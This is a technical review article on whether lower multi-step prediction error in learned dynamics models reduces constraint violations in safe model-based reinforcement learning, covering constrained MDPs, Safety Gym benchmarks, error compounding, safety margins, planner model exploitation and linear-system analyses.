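# Does lower long-horizon prediction error reduce constraint violations in model-based reinforcement learning?

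## Constraint violations, learned models and prediction error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and its return is the total reward it collects in one episode. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also fits a dynamics model, usually a neural network, to recorded experience. This model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Feeding the model's predictions back into it produces a predicted trajectory, called a rollout, which lets the agent compare courses of action without trying them.

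Planning with a learned model is attractive where some outcomes are unacceptable, since a robot that can predict a collision can avoid it. But if the model predicts the wrong position for an obstacle, the robot can hit it, and small errors tend to grow with every step of a rollout. Researchers have therefore proposed training models to be accurate over many steps. The question is whether lower prediction error at long horizons leads to fewer constraint violations when the agent acts in the real environment. Most of the relevant experiments measured return rather than violations, so they are only indirect evidence.

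### Budgets and hard limits

The usual formalism is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward r. The constrained version adds a cost c, which marks unsafe behaviour, and a bound d. In the form that Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use for their experiments, the agent must

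maximise E[ Σ r(t) ] subject to E[ Σ c(t) ] ≤ d,

where the sums run over the steps of one episode and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Ray and colleagues argue for keeping cost apart from reward. A designer who subtracts a penalty from the reward instead has to guess its size: too small a penalty yields unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the agent from learning anything.

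A bound d on expected cost limits only the average cost per episode, so a policy can meet it and still have some very unsafe episodes. Suppose that each unsafe step costs 1 and that d is 25. A policy with no unsafe steps in 95 episodes out of 100, and 500 unsafe steps in each of the other five, meets the bound exactly. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) raises this objection to expected-cost bounds and replaces them with a hard limit, which the agent must respect at every step of every trajectory. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the hard limit as P[ c(t) ≤ ξ ] = 1 for all t, where ξ is the highest cost allowed in a single step. The chance constraint falls between the two and caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state.

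These forms are related because the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a tight enough budget implies a chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this by choosing costs so that the budget caps the expected number of unsafe steps, and hence the probability of an unsafe episode, at δ (exactly so if later costs are not discounted). But a chance constraint at δ does not cap the expected number of unsafe steps at δ. A policy that enters the unsafe region in one episode out of a thousand and stays there for 100 steps has a failure probability of 0.001 and an expected count of 0.1. The budget and the hard limit coincide only at d = 0, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are practically always zero. *FISAR* (2020) uses this equivalence to turn a per-step constraint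 into a cumulative one, with a binary cost summed without discounting.

It also matters when the violations happen. Ray and colleagues report both the average episode cost of the current policy and a cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps taken. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a bound of 25, a training run whose average episode cost equals the bound has a cost rate of 0.025. They acknowledge that a bad start can be hidden in the average of a long run, and that a run that swings between cautious and reckless policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one. They also point out that model-free methods that store no past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them, and they consider model-based methods promising for that reason. A model-based agent still needs some violations as examples if it also has to learn the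 cost function.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Many of the violation counts in this field come from two simulated benchmarks. OpenAI's release note *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced the older one and called for algorithms that are safe even while they learn. In Safety Gym, a robot (the simple Point, the wheeled Car or the four-legged Doggo) has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The environment also contains hazards (circles on the ground that the robot must not enter), fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random with each episode. At every step the environment returns a reward and a separate cost, which is 1 if the robot has done something unsafe and 0 otherwise. A robot that crosses a hazard in three steps incurs a cost of 3, and one that gets stuck there can incur hundreds. Episode cost in these tasks is therefore the number of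 unsafe steps, regardless of how bad each one was.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on current physics software and added robots and tasks, including running tasks with a speed limit. It reports episode cost as a multiple of the limit of 25. On PointGoal1, where the Point robot must reach a series of goals among hazards, PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, scored 1.93. TRPO-Lagrangian, a constrained algorithm, scored 0.91 and so counts as compliant, but its policy still takes about 23 unsafe steps per episode and would fail under a hard limit. Work on hard constraints, such as *SB-TRPO* (2025), also uses these tasks, so readers have to check which standard was used for each result.

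### Two uses of a learned model

An agent can plan with its model at every step. In model predictive control the agent observes the current state and searches for a sequence of actions that scores well in the model over a fixed number of steps, the planning horizon. It carries out only the first action, observes the new state and searches again. The simplest search, random shooting, draws many action sequences at random and takes the best. The cross-entropy method refines its guesses:

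1. It draws a set of action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. It rolls each sequence out through the model and scores it.
3. It keeps the few best sequences and refits the mean and variance of the distribution to them.
4. It repeats the procedure until the spread is small or a set number of rounds has passed.

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a safety check to the third step. The planner discards every sampled action sequence with a predicted violation and ranks the rest by reward. If all the sequences have predicted violations, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, so the agent always acts.

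The other use is to generate synthetic data. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start rollouts from states the agent has visited, run each for k steps under the current policy, and train the policy on the imagined transitions. They keep k small because errors accumulate. Their analysis bounds how far the real return can fall below the return predicted by the model. For full-length rollouts, the bound on this gap grows with the square of the effective horizon, the number of steps over which future reward matters substantially. Their initial bound for k-step rollouts is best at k = 0, which means not using the model. They could justify a positive k only after measuring how well models generalise to slightly changed policies, and then only for low model error. The analysis bounds return and has no term for constraint violations.

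Training inside a model has since spread to much larger systems. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot policy that acts on images and language instructions. It optimises the policy entirely inside a video-prediction model, under a cost constraint, and describes the same accumulation of error as the model conditions on its own output. Some agents use a model for both training and planning, with a policy trained on synthetic data guiding the planner.

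A planner starts each search from a freshly observed state, so the model error accumulated in one rollout does not carry over into the next. A policy trained on synthetic data, however, retains the model's errors in its parameters until further training removes them.

### One-step, multi-step and direct multi-step models

Write s(t) for the recorded state, a(t) for the recorded action and f for the model. One-step training minimises the average over the data of

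‖ s(t+1) − f(s(t), a(t)) ‖².

Every input here is a real state. In a rollout, by contrast, the model receives its own predictions: ŝ(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)), then ŝ(t+2) = f(ŝ(t+1), a(t+1)), and so on. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error*, identify two problems with this. The inputs drift away from the kind of data on which the model was trained, and each error passes into all later predictions. The weighted multi-step loss counts those later errors in training:

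α₁ ‖ s(t+1) − ŝ(t+1) ‖² + α₂ ‖ s(t+2) − ŝ(t+2) ‖² + … + αₕ ‖ s(t+h) − ŝ(t+h) ‖².

The weights α sum to 1, and h is the loss horizon. At h = 1 the expression reduces to the one-step loss. Both losses train the same kind of model, which predicts one step and must be applied repeatedly to its own output to predict further. The losses differ only in which prediction errors they include.

A direct multi-step model fits a separate predictor for each distance ahead instead of chaining one-step predictions. Each predictor takes the starting state and the planned actions and returns the state j steps later. For example, suppose the state is a single number and there are no actions. A one-step model x(t+1) = m·x(t) predicts m²·x(t) two steps ahead, whichever loss was used to fit m. A direct model fits one coefficient for one step and another for two steps, and the second need not be the square of the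 first. This flexibility requires more parameters. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear setting in which a system with four state variables and one control input needs 20 coefficients for a one-step model and 560 for a direct model of ten steps.

### How errors compound

Suppose a system's state starts at 1 and grows by 2% per step, x(t+1) = 1.02·x(t), with a safety limit of 2. If the learned model's coefficient is 1.01, its one-step error is just under 1% of the state, which would look excellent on held-out data.

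| Step | Real state | Model rollout | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 36 | 2.04 | 1.43 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 2.69 | 1.64 | 1.05 |

The real state passes the limit at step 36. The rollout from the start is still at 1.64 at step 50, well inside the safe region, and does not reach 2 until step 70.

Replanning only partly makes up for the wrong coefficient. A planner that looks 20 steps ahead with the correct coefficient would first predict the crossing when it reaches step 16. With a coefficient of 1.01, it doesn't predict the crossing until step 25, even though it starts from the real state each time it replans. Whether this nine-step delay matters depends on how quickly the agent can brake.

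Errors do not always grow this way. If the true coefficient is 0.90 and the model's is 0.89, the same 0.01 error never produces a gap above 0.04 between trajectories that start at 1, because both shrink towards zero. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks on simulated linear systems whose stability they could set. For stable systems, the error soon levelled off. Close to instability, accuracy degraded quickly, and for unstable systems the errors grew too fast to plot. Of the factors they varied, the system's dynamics had the strongest influence on long-horizon error.

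### Ensembles

A single network's prediction does not show whether the network had enough data to make it reliable. A common solution is to train several models on the same task, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) train five networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded data. The networks agree where data are plentiful and diverge far from the data. Each network also outputs a variance, which captures randomness in the environment that more data would not remove. To plan, Chua and colleagues send a set of simulated particles through the networks and average the reward.

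An average may be the wrong summary for safety. Liu and colleagues average the predicted reward over the ensemble but take the worst case for cost, so the planner counts a violation at a step if any member predicts one. Suppose that three models of the growing system have the coefficients 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. Their mean is the faulty 1.01, but the worst-case rule still flags the crossing at step 36. This protection depends on the members disagreeing, and if all three had learned 1.01, the ensemble would show no uncertainty.

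### What papers report as prediction error

Studies use the phrase for several quantities:

- Squared error over a window. Somalwar and colleagues sum the squared differences between predicted and recorded values over all steps up to the horizon. Lambert and colleagues instead report a mean squared error for each step separately, with the states rescaled to a common range, which shows how the error grows.
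- R2 at a horizon. This is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the data, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model that always predicts the mean scores 0. Benechehab and colleagues aggregate it over horizons of up to 50 steps.
- Log-likelihood. For a model that outputs a probability distribution, this is the logarithm of the probability (density) that it assigned to the recorded next state. It rewards a model for being accurate and also for stating its uncertainty correctly. Chua and colleagues train their networks with its negative as the loss.

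None of these measures is a count of violations, and none depends on the direction of an error. If the coefficient in the example is 1.03 instead of 1.01, the mean squared error of the rollout over 50 steps more than doubles, from 0.27 to 0.59, but the model predicts the crossing at step 24, twelve steps early. It is the worse model by every measure of long-horizon accuracy, yet a planner that relies on it will brake sooner. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how prediction errors can make a safety filter, a component that overrides an agent's actions when they look dangerous, either needlessly conservative or overconfident in unsafe regions.

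The metrics also average over the recorded states and usually over all state variables. A violation depends on which side of a boundary the state falls, so a ten-centimetre error that is harmless in open space can change whether a violation is predicted at the edge of a hazard. If the agent also learns the cost function, it can predict the state correctly and still miss the violation. Liu and colleagues warn that a cost classifier trained mostly on safe data can reach high accuracy by labelling everything safe. If 2.5% of steps are unsafe, such a classifier is right 97.5% of the time but detects no violations.

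Finally, the test data come from actions chosen by an earlier policy, but the agent chooses its own. It may favour actions that look good only because the model mispredicts their outcomes, a problem known as model exploitation. Benechehab and colleagues therefore separate static evaluation, on held-out data, from dynamic evaluation, in which an agent trained with the model acts in the environment. Their dynamic evaluation measures return. Counting violations also requires closed-loop evaluation of this kind, with the constraint cost recorded at every real step.

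## Why better prediction should reduce violations, and a case where it does not

An agent that checks its plans against a learned model can break a limit unexpectedly only if a plan that looked safe in the model turns out to be unsafe. Such plans should become rarer as the model's rollouts get closer to the real trajectories. Two short results make this argument precise, one for hard limits and one for budgets on expected cost.

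### A margin as large as the error

Suppose the agent executes a plan of H steps, and every state the model predicted lies within a distance δ of the state that actually occurs:

‖ s(t) − ŝ(t) ‖ ≤ δ for t = 1, …, H.

Suppose also that the planner accepts a plan only if all its predicted states are more than δ away from the unsafe region. Then the real trajectory cannot enter that region, because an unsafe real state s(t) would lie within δ of ŝ(t), and the planner would have rejected the plan. The proof requires no assumption about the environment or the kind of model. The margin can also vary by step, which is useful because prediction error usually grows over a rollout.

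If the margin is fixed, model error smaller than the margin cannot cause a violation on the plan in question. If the designer instead sets the margin to match the error, a better model lets the planner accept more plans. For example, a robot 0.6 m wide driving through the middle of a 1 m doorway has 0.2 m of clearance on each side. The planner must reject every path through the doorway if the margin δ is 0.25 m, but it can accept paths near the middle if δ is 0.1 m.

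In practice, nobody knows δ in advance. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) estimates it with conformal prediction, which sets an error threshold from the errors observed on calibration examples. The method measures the gap between a nominal model's trajectories and the true ones, then tightens the constraints by the resulting threshold. Any control sequence that satisfies the tightened constraints in the nominal model then satisfies the original constraints in the true system, with a probability chosen beforehand.

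*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) applies the same reasoning to one-step predictions, in a shield that restricts the agent's actions. The shield's safety function is positive in safe states and changes by at most L per unit change in either of its two inputs. Both inputs come from the predicted state and each may be off by up to Γ, so the shield allows only actions whose predicted safety value exceeds 2LΓ.

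A measured threshold holds for trajectories like those in the calibration set, but a new policy may produce different ones. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses the case where other agents react to the robot, so changing the robot's policy also changes their behaviour. Its method widens the old threshold by an upper bound on that change before the new policy is deployed. If a planner replans at every step, a safe plan must also exist at the next step, which a small δ alone does not guarantee.

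### The bound for expected cost

A budget limits an average over episodes, so the comparison is between probability distributions. Let p(t) be the distribution of the state at step t when a policy acts in the real environment, and p̂(t) the distribution when the same policy acts in the model. Let the cost c(s) lie between 0 and 1. At step t, the real expected cost exceeds the predicted one by

Σ [ p(t, s) − p̂(t, s) ] · c(s), summed over all states s.

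States to which the model gives too much probability contribute negative terms or zero, so leaving them out can only increase the sum. In the terms that remain, c(s) is at most 1. The sum is therefore no larger than the total probability by which p(t) exceeds p̂(t). This quantity is the total variation distance, TV, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Adding up the steps of an episode gives

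real expected cost − predicted expected cost ≤ Σ TV( p(t), p̂(t) ), summed over all steps t.

Swapping the two distributions gives the same bound in the other direction. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this step for rewards between 0 and 1, and the same step applies unchanged to costs.

A policy therefore meets a budget d if its predicted cost is below d by a margin of at least the sum of these distances. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proves a result of this form for policies trained in a simulator to a stricter cost limit than the real one. The real cost stays below the real limit by at least the difference between the two limits, minus a term for the simulator's error and a small term for costs beyond the end of the recorded trajectories.

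The sum includes the model's error at every step of the episode, which is the formal reason to care about accuracy at long horizons. Bounds that start from the one-step error are much weaker. Suppose the model's next-state distribution is always within ε of the real one in total variation. Lobel and Parr show that at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap between the two state distributions remains after each step, so after t steps their distance is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t. In earlier proofs, the bound on this distance grows in proportion to t without limit, and *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) also uses a linear bound.

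For an episode of 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, the linear version allows a cost gap of about 500 and Lobel and Parr's version about 368. The usual budget in Safety Gym is 25. Even for a policy with a predicted cost of zero, ε would have to be about 0.00005 or less for the one-step bound to guarantee a cost within that budget. If the actual distances averaged 0.01 over the 1,000 steps, the gap could not exceed 10.

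Total variation, however, does not account for how close a wrong prediction is to the true state. If the environment and the model are both deterministic and the predicted position is a millimetre off, the two distributions do not overlap and the total variation distance is 1. A low squared error therefore does not guarantee a small bound. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) states its bound for a wider family of distances, some of which do treat a small displacement as a small error. Such a distance helps only if the expected future cost changes gradually with the state, and a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard may prevent that.

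### Errors on the trajectories the agent executes

The margin argument and the cost bound both concern the plan or policy that the agent executes, not the average error on recorded data. The same is true of related bounds, although they weight one-step errors differently. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sums them along the policy's trajectories in the real environment. Ma and colleagues weight them by how often the policy visits each state in the learned model. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) takes the largest error over all states.

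These quantities can differ greatly from a test score. Suppose a narrow passage makes up 0.1% of the recorded data, and the model's error, in total variation, is 0.5 inside the passage and zero elsewhere. The model's average error on the data is 0.0005. If a new policy spends half its time in the passage, the model's average error under that policy is 0.25, 500 times higher. Long rollouts on held-out data don't solve this problem, because an earlier policy chose the actions in that data.

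### A vehicle that must stop at a line

Lower prediction error can fail to reduce violations even when the test data cover exactly the right situations. In a constructed example, a vehicle must stop at or before a line 20 m ahead. The planner can choose a braking plan for any stopping point, and it picks the plan whose predicted stop is furthest without crossing the line. Model A overpredicts the stopping point by 0.5 m, and model B underpredicts it by 0.1 m.

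With either model, the planner selects the plan predicted to stop the vehicle at 20 m. The vehicle actually stops at 19.5 m with model A and at 20.1 m with model B.

| Model and margin | Squared error (m²) | Real stopping point | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no margin | 0.25 | 0.5 m before the line | Never |
| B, no margin | 0.01 | 0.1 m past the line | Every time |
| B, margin of 0.1 m | 0.01 | At the line | Never |

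Model B's squared error is 25 times lower than model A's, yet replacing A with B without changing the planner raises the violation rate from 0 to 100%. Adding a margin of 0.1 m prevents these violations, and the vehicle still stops half a metre closer to the line than it did with model A. A more accurate model allows better performance at the same level of safety, provided that the planner's margin covers the remaining error.

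Whether a model's error is safe also depends on the constraint. Suppose the vehicle has to clear a railway crossing that ends at 20 m, and the planner picks the shortest stop predicted to clear it. With the same models as before, A now leaves the vehicle on the tracks at 19.5 m, while B takes it safely to 20.1 m. For expected cost, Tangri and Calliess likewise note that the simulator's error reduces the slack below the limit only when the simulator is optimistic, meaning that it predicts a lower cost than the policy actually incurs.

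A constant error in the predicted stopping point would be easy to correct, so suppose that the error varies from stop to stop, following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the planner aims for the line itself, with no margin, the vehicle crosses it in half of all stops, whatever the value of σ. A more accurate model shortens the overshoots but does not reduce their number, so the total cost, at 1 per violation, stays the same. With a margin of 0.1 m, the vehicle crosses the line in 16% of stops at σ = 0.1 m, 2.3% at σ = 0.05 m and 0.003% at σ = 0.025 m. An experiment that compares models under a planner without a margin could therefore find that accuracy has no effect on the number of violations, even though it would have a large effect with a modest margin.

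Tangri and Calliess separate safety from accuracy further. Their method trains a candidate policy in a simulator, but deploys it only if it passes a statistical test on real trajectories collected by a policy already known to be safe. The test reweights those trajectories to estimate the candidate's constraint cost. Under the test's assumptions, which include a known limit on the weights, an inaccurate simulator does not weaken the safety guarantee. But it can produce candidates whose costs are closer to the allowed limit, and the test needs more real data to approve them.

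### Model exploitation and the size of the search

The planner compares many plans and keeps the one that looks best, so the model's error can depend on which plan it picks, which the discussion so far has not considered. A plan can look good because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and choosing the best-looking plan selects for both. This is how model exploitation arises. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states in which an otherwise accurate model is wrong. They add that a model with large errors can still produce a good policy if the policy never visits the states where those errors occur.

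Another constructed example shows the effect of search. Suppose the model misclassifies each unsafe plan as safe with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. If the search considers N unsafe plans, the chance that the model misclassifies at least one is 1 − 0.99^N.

| Error rate per unsafe plan | Unsafe candidates | Chance that at least one looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 39% |
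| 0.5% | 500 | 92% |

Halving the error rate helps, but a search five times as large more than cancels the gain.

An unsafe plan that wrongly looks safe does harm only if the planner chooses it over the safe candidates. Suppose the planner also has 100 safe candidates, and the model correctly classifies all of them as safe. If predicted reward is unrelated to safety, the planner picks an unsafe plan about 1% of the time. If every unsafe plan is a shortcut with a higher predicted reward than any safe plan, the planner picks an unsafe one 63% of the time. Tasks with hazards between the robot and its goal are closer to the shortcut case.

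The assumption of independence is also a simplification. Similar plans tend to share the same errors, so the chance that at least one unsafe candidate is predicted to be safe is lower than the table suggests. But the cross-entropy method draws new candidates around the best ones it has found, so an error that makes one plan look better than it is can lead the method to sample many more plans like it.

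How much a more accurate model offsets a larger search depends on how its errors are distributed. Doubling the number of candidate plans roughly cancels a halving of the error rate. But suppose the errors are normally distributed and an unsafe plan looks safe only if its error exceeds a fixed size. Halving the standard deviation then cuts a 1% error rate to about 0.00016%, and no realistic increase in search would offset that. A lower average error doesn't offer this protection if the model is accurate on most plans and badly wrong on a few.

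*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses planners that look for the plan whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal image. These planners score plans by this distance, not by a safety cost. If N candidate plans are about equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the best-scoring one looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N), which is 3.0σ for 100 candidates and 4.3σ for 10,000.

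They then made the search four times larger. On PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, most failures occurred because the planner had not tried a good plan. Successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96 with one model and from 68 to 70 with another. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the failures came from misjudged outcomes. The larger search lowered the predicted distance on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43 with one model. They rose from 27 to 34 with the other, which could be due to chance. Improvements in the predicted distance had almost no correlation with improvements in the real distance.

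*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Tian and colleagues executed the planner's current plan after every round of the cross-entropy method. On Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted distance to the goal kept falling during the 30 rounds of the standard search. Of the problems that the planner had solved at some point in those rounds, its final plan failed 52%. Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from single rounds. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted distance between two candidates reflected a real difference at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. The rest was model error, so by round 20 the planner was selecting mostly on error.

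The failures on Wall were traced to a fault in the training data. The recorded positions moved only half as far per action as the agent did in the images, so the model underestimated how far actions moved the agent. Its validation loss, the error on held-out data, still looked normal. Fine-tuning on corrected positions cut the share of problems that the planner solved and then lost from 52% to 5%. On another task, TwoRoom, a general gain in accuracy did not reduce this share. Recomputing the network's normalisation statistics lowered the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of lost problems rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

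These experiments measured whether the agent reached its goal, so they support the mechanism but are only indirect evidence about violations. The effect is also far from universal. In six of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems that earlier plans had solved. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) looked for model exploitation on PointGoal1 by comparing the predicted return of each executed plan with the return received. Every planner overestimated its return by nearly the same amount, with no sign that combining gradient-based optimisation with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. The overestimation was expected because the method deliberately fits its estimate of future return towards the high end. The comparison covered only return,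 so a planner could still underestimate cost.

*Back on Track* (2026) keeps the search close to familiar actions by sampling candidates around the action proposed by an existing policy, and reports that this reduces model exploitation without eliminating it. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the remaining risk. The model's error on the first candidates a planner samples is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty for the mismatch between the candidate and training distributions. This bound no longer applies directly once the planner starts to concentrate its samples on the best candidates.

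### Which errors cause violations

Squared error ignores direction, so multi-step training reduces optimistic errors about safety only to the extent that it reduces errors in general. Model B's 0.1 m error was harmful and model A's 0.5 m error was not, so a study would have to report the signed error in the distance to the limit to predict violations.

Where the error occurs matters as much as its sign. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot whose model loses track of a partly hidden obstacle and so predicts a clear path. This mistake may barely change the prediction error averaged over all state variables.

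The margin argument also fails if the error exceeds δ at even one step, so it depends on the worst case along the plan. The worst case over all states is hard to obtain. Zanger and colleagues replace the maximum error in their bound with an average over states generated by the model, because they cannot compute the maximum and expect it to restrict policy updates too severely. This makes the method usable but the guarantee approximate.

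The planner's choices determine which prediction errors affect safety. Two models with the same errors on a fixed set of plans can differ in safety if one planner tries 100 candidates and the other tries 10,000, or if the risky plans have higher predicted reward in one task than in another. The relevant error is the error on the planner's chosen plans, measured after selection. Held-out long-horizon error can substitute for this error only when the planner stays close to the recorded behaviour.

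## Linear systems, where one-step and multi-step models can be compared exactly

The long-horizon error of a neural network depends on its architecture, its data and its training run, so it is hard to attribute to the loss alone. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, the expected error of each training method can be derived mathematically. Somalwar and colleagues do this for one-step training, multi-step training and direct multi-step models. Their system is

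x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + noise,

where x is the state, u is the control input (the action), and A and B are unknown matrices. The system is stable, so without inputs and noise its state decays to zero. Each method learns from the same recorded trajectory of N steps with random inputs. It then predicts the next H observations from the latest observation and the planned inputs. The score is the expected squared error on a new trajectory, summed over the H steps.

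### When the model observes the full state

If the model observes the full state, all three methods can represent the true dynamics exactly. Future noise causes some error that no model can avoid. The excess error beyond this comes from limited data and shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Somalwar and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the excess error is lowest for one-step training, higher for multi-step training and highest for the direct model, though ties are possible.

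In this setting, one-step least squares uses the data as efficiently as any estimator can when the dataset is large enough. A multi-step loss compares predictions with states several steps later, which contain the accumulated noise of all those steps. The direct model has the same problem, and it is fitted without using the fact that two steps of the dynamics are one step applied twice.

The size of the difference depends on the system. For a single state variable with no inputs, noise of variance 1 and a loss horizon of 2, the formulas give the following excess errors two steps ahead, multiplied by N.

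| True coefficient | One-step training | Multi-step training | Direct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 3.24 | 3.35 | 3.43 |

With a coefficient of 0.1, almost nothing of the starting state remains after two steps. A chained model squares its small estimated coefficient, which makes the estimation error negligible, while the direct model has to estimate a number close to zero from noisy data. When the coefficient is near 1, the two methods have almost the same error. The difference is also small in between. With 100 recorded steps and a coefficient of 0.5, the direct model's error is higher by 0.0075, compared with an unavoidable error of 1.25. But the difference grows with the horizon, and the extra parameters for inputs add to it.

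### When part of the state is hidden

Somalwar and colleagues then give the model only noisy, partial observations of the state, while it still treats each observation as the full state. The model is now misspecified, meaning that no choice of its parameters reproduces the true dynamics, so more data cannot remove the resulting error. The ranking reverses. In the limit of infinite data, the direct model has the lowest error, followed by multi-step training and then one-step training, again with ties possible.

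One-step and multi-step training both fit a model from the same set of chained models, but only multi-step training minimizes error over the whole horizon. The direct model is not limited to that set.

One of their examples has two state variables. Both keep 90% of their value at each step, and the second is also added to the first. The sensor reports only the first. With unlimited data, one-step training arrives at a coefficient of 0.99, because the hidden variable tends to sustain the first one for a while. The rollout extends this slow initial decline indefinitely. After an observation of 10, the forecasts are:

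| Steps ahead | One-step model, chained | Best direct model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 3.7 |

A one-step model that also received earlier observations could estimate the hidden variable, which would weaken the case for direct prediction. The advantage of direct prediction therefore depends on the model's inputs as well as on the environment.

A nonlinear simulation produced the same two rankings at horizons from 5 to 25 steps. The test was mild because adding the square of one variable to the state makes the system linear, apart from noise terms.

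### Control with the three kinds of model

Somalwar and colleagues also used the models for model predictive control, with a planning horizon equal to the prediction horizon. The controller minimises the sum of squared states and inputs. It has no safety limits, so the results concern control cost and stability, not constraint violations.

They prove that, when the full state is observed, one-step training leads to no higher excess control cost than multi-step training, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially with the horizon. Their simulation with a 20-step horizon was consistent with this result. The model with multi-step training ranks ahead of the direct model in prediction, but in the simulation its control cost improved more slowly with data. Lower long-horizon error thus went with worse control, even though the system was linear and the planning horizon matched the horizon used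 to score the models.

When part of the state was hidden, the direct model had a clear advantage. In one system, only the controller built on it kept the state from growing without limit, on average over 2,500 datasets. That system is stable without control, so the controllers built on the other two models caused the instability. This result is the most relevant to safety, because a state that grows without limit eventually leaves any bounded safe region. In a system that decays faster, the one-step model's controller failed to stabilise the state only when the model had little data.

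### From parameter uncertainty to a tightened constraint

Adding a safety limit changes the problem, because the planner now has to allow for the model's error. Köhler, Wabersich and colleagues (2022), in *State space models vs. multi-step predictors in predictive control*, compare how recursive one-step models and direct multi-step models do this. They consider limits of the form h·x(k) ≤ 1, each of which must hold with probability p at step k. If the model is known exactly and the noise is Gaussian, this is equivalent to

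h·x̄(k) + c·s(k) ≤ 1,

where x̄(k) is the predicted mean state, s(k) is the standard deviation of h·x(k), and c depends on p (1.64 for 95%). This is called constraint tightening: the planner must keep the mean c standard deviations inside the limit. Both kinds of model give the same plan.

If the parameters are estimated from data, three more steps are needed:

1. Compute a region that contains the true parameters with probability δ.
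2. Raise the required probability from p to p/δ, to allow for the chance that the region misses them. With p = 95% and δ = 98%, it rises to 96.9% and c to 1.87.
3. Require the tightened constraint to hold for every set of parameters in the region.

The third step is simple for a direct model because its predicted mean is linear in its parameters. The worst case has a formula:

h·x̄(k) + r·e(k) + c·s̄(k) ≤ 1.

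Here e(k) is the standard error of the predicted h·x̄(k), r is the radius of the region in standard errors, and s̄(k) is the largest standard deviation of h·x(k) within the region. The error e(k) depends on the planned inputs, so the planner can sometimes shrink the margin by choosing gentler ones. Each of the two margins is as small as the region allows, but their sum is slightly too cautious because the two worst cases may occur at different parameter values.

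A recursive model multiplies its uncertain matrix by itself at every step, so the exact worst case is generally intractable. Designers instead use a tube, a sequence of sets that must contain the state. Each set must cover every state reachable from the previous set under any allowed parameters. Because the sets have a fixed, simple shape, each is somewhat larger than the region it must cover, and the excess carries over to the next.

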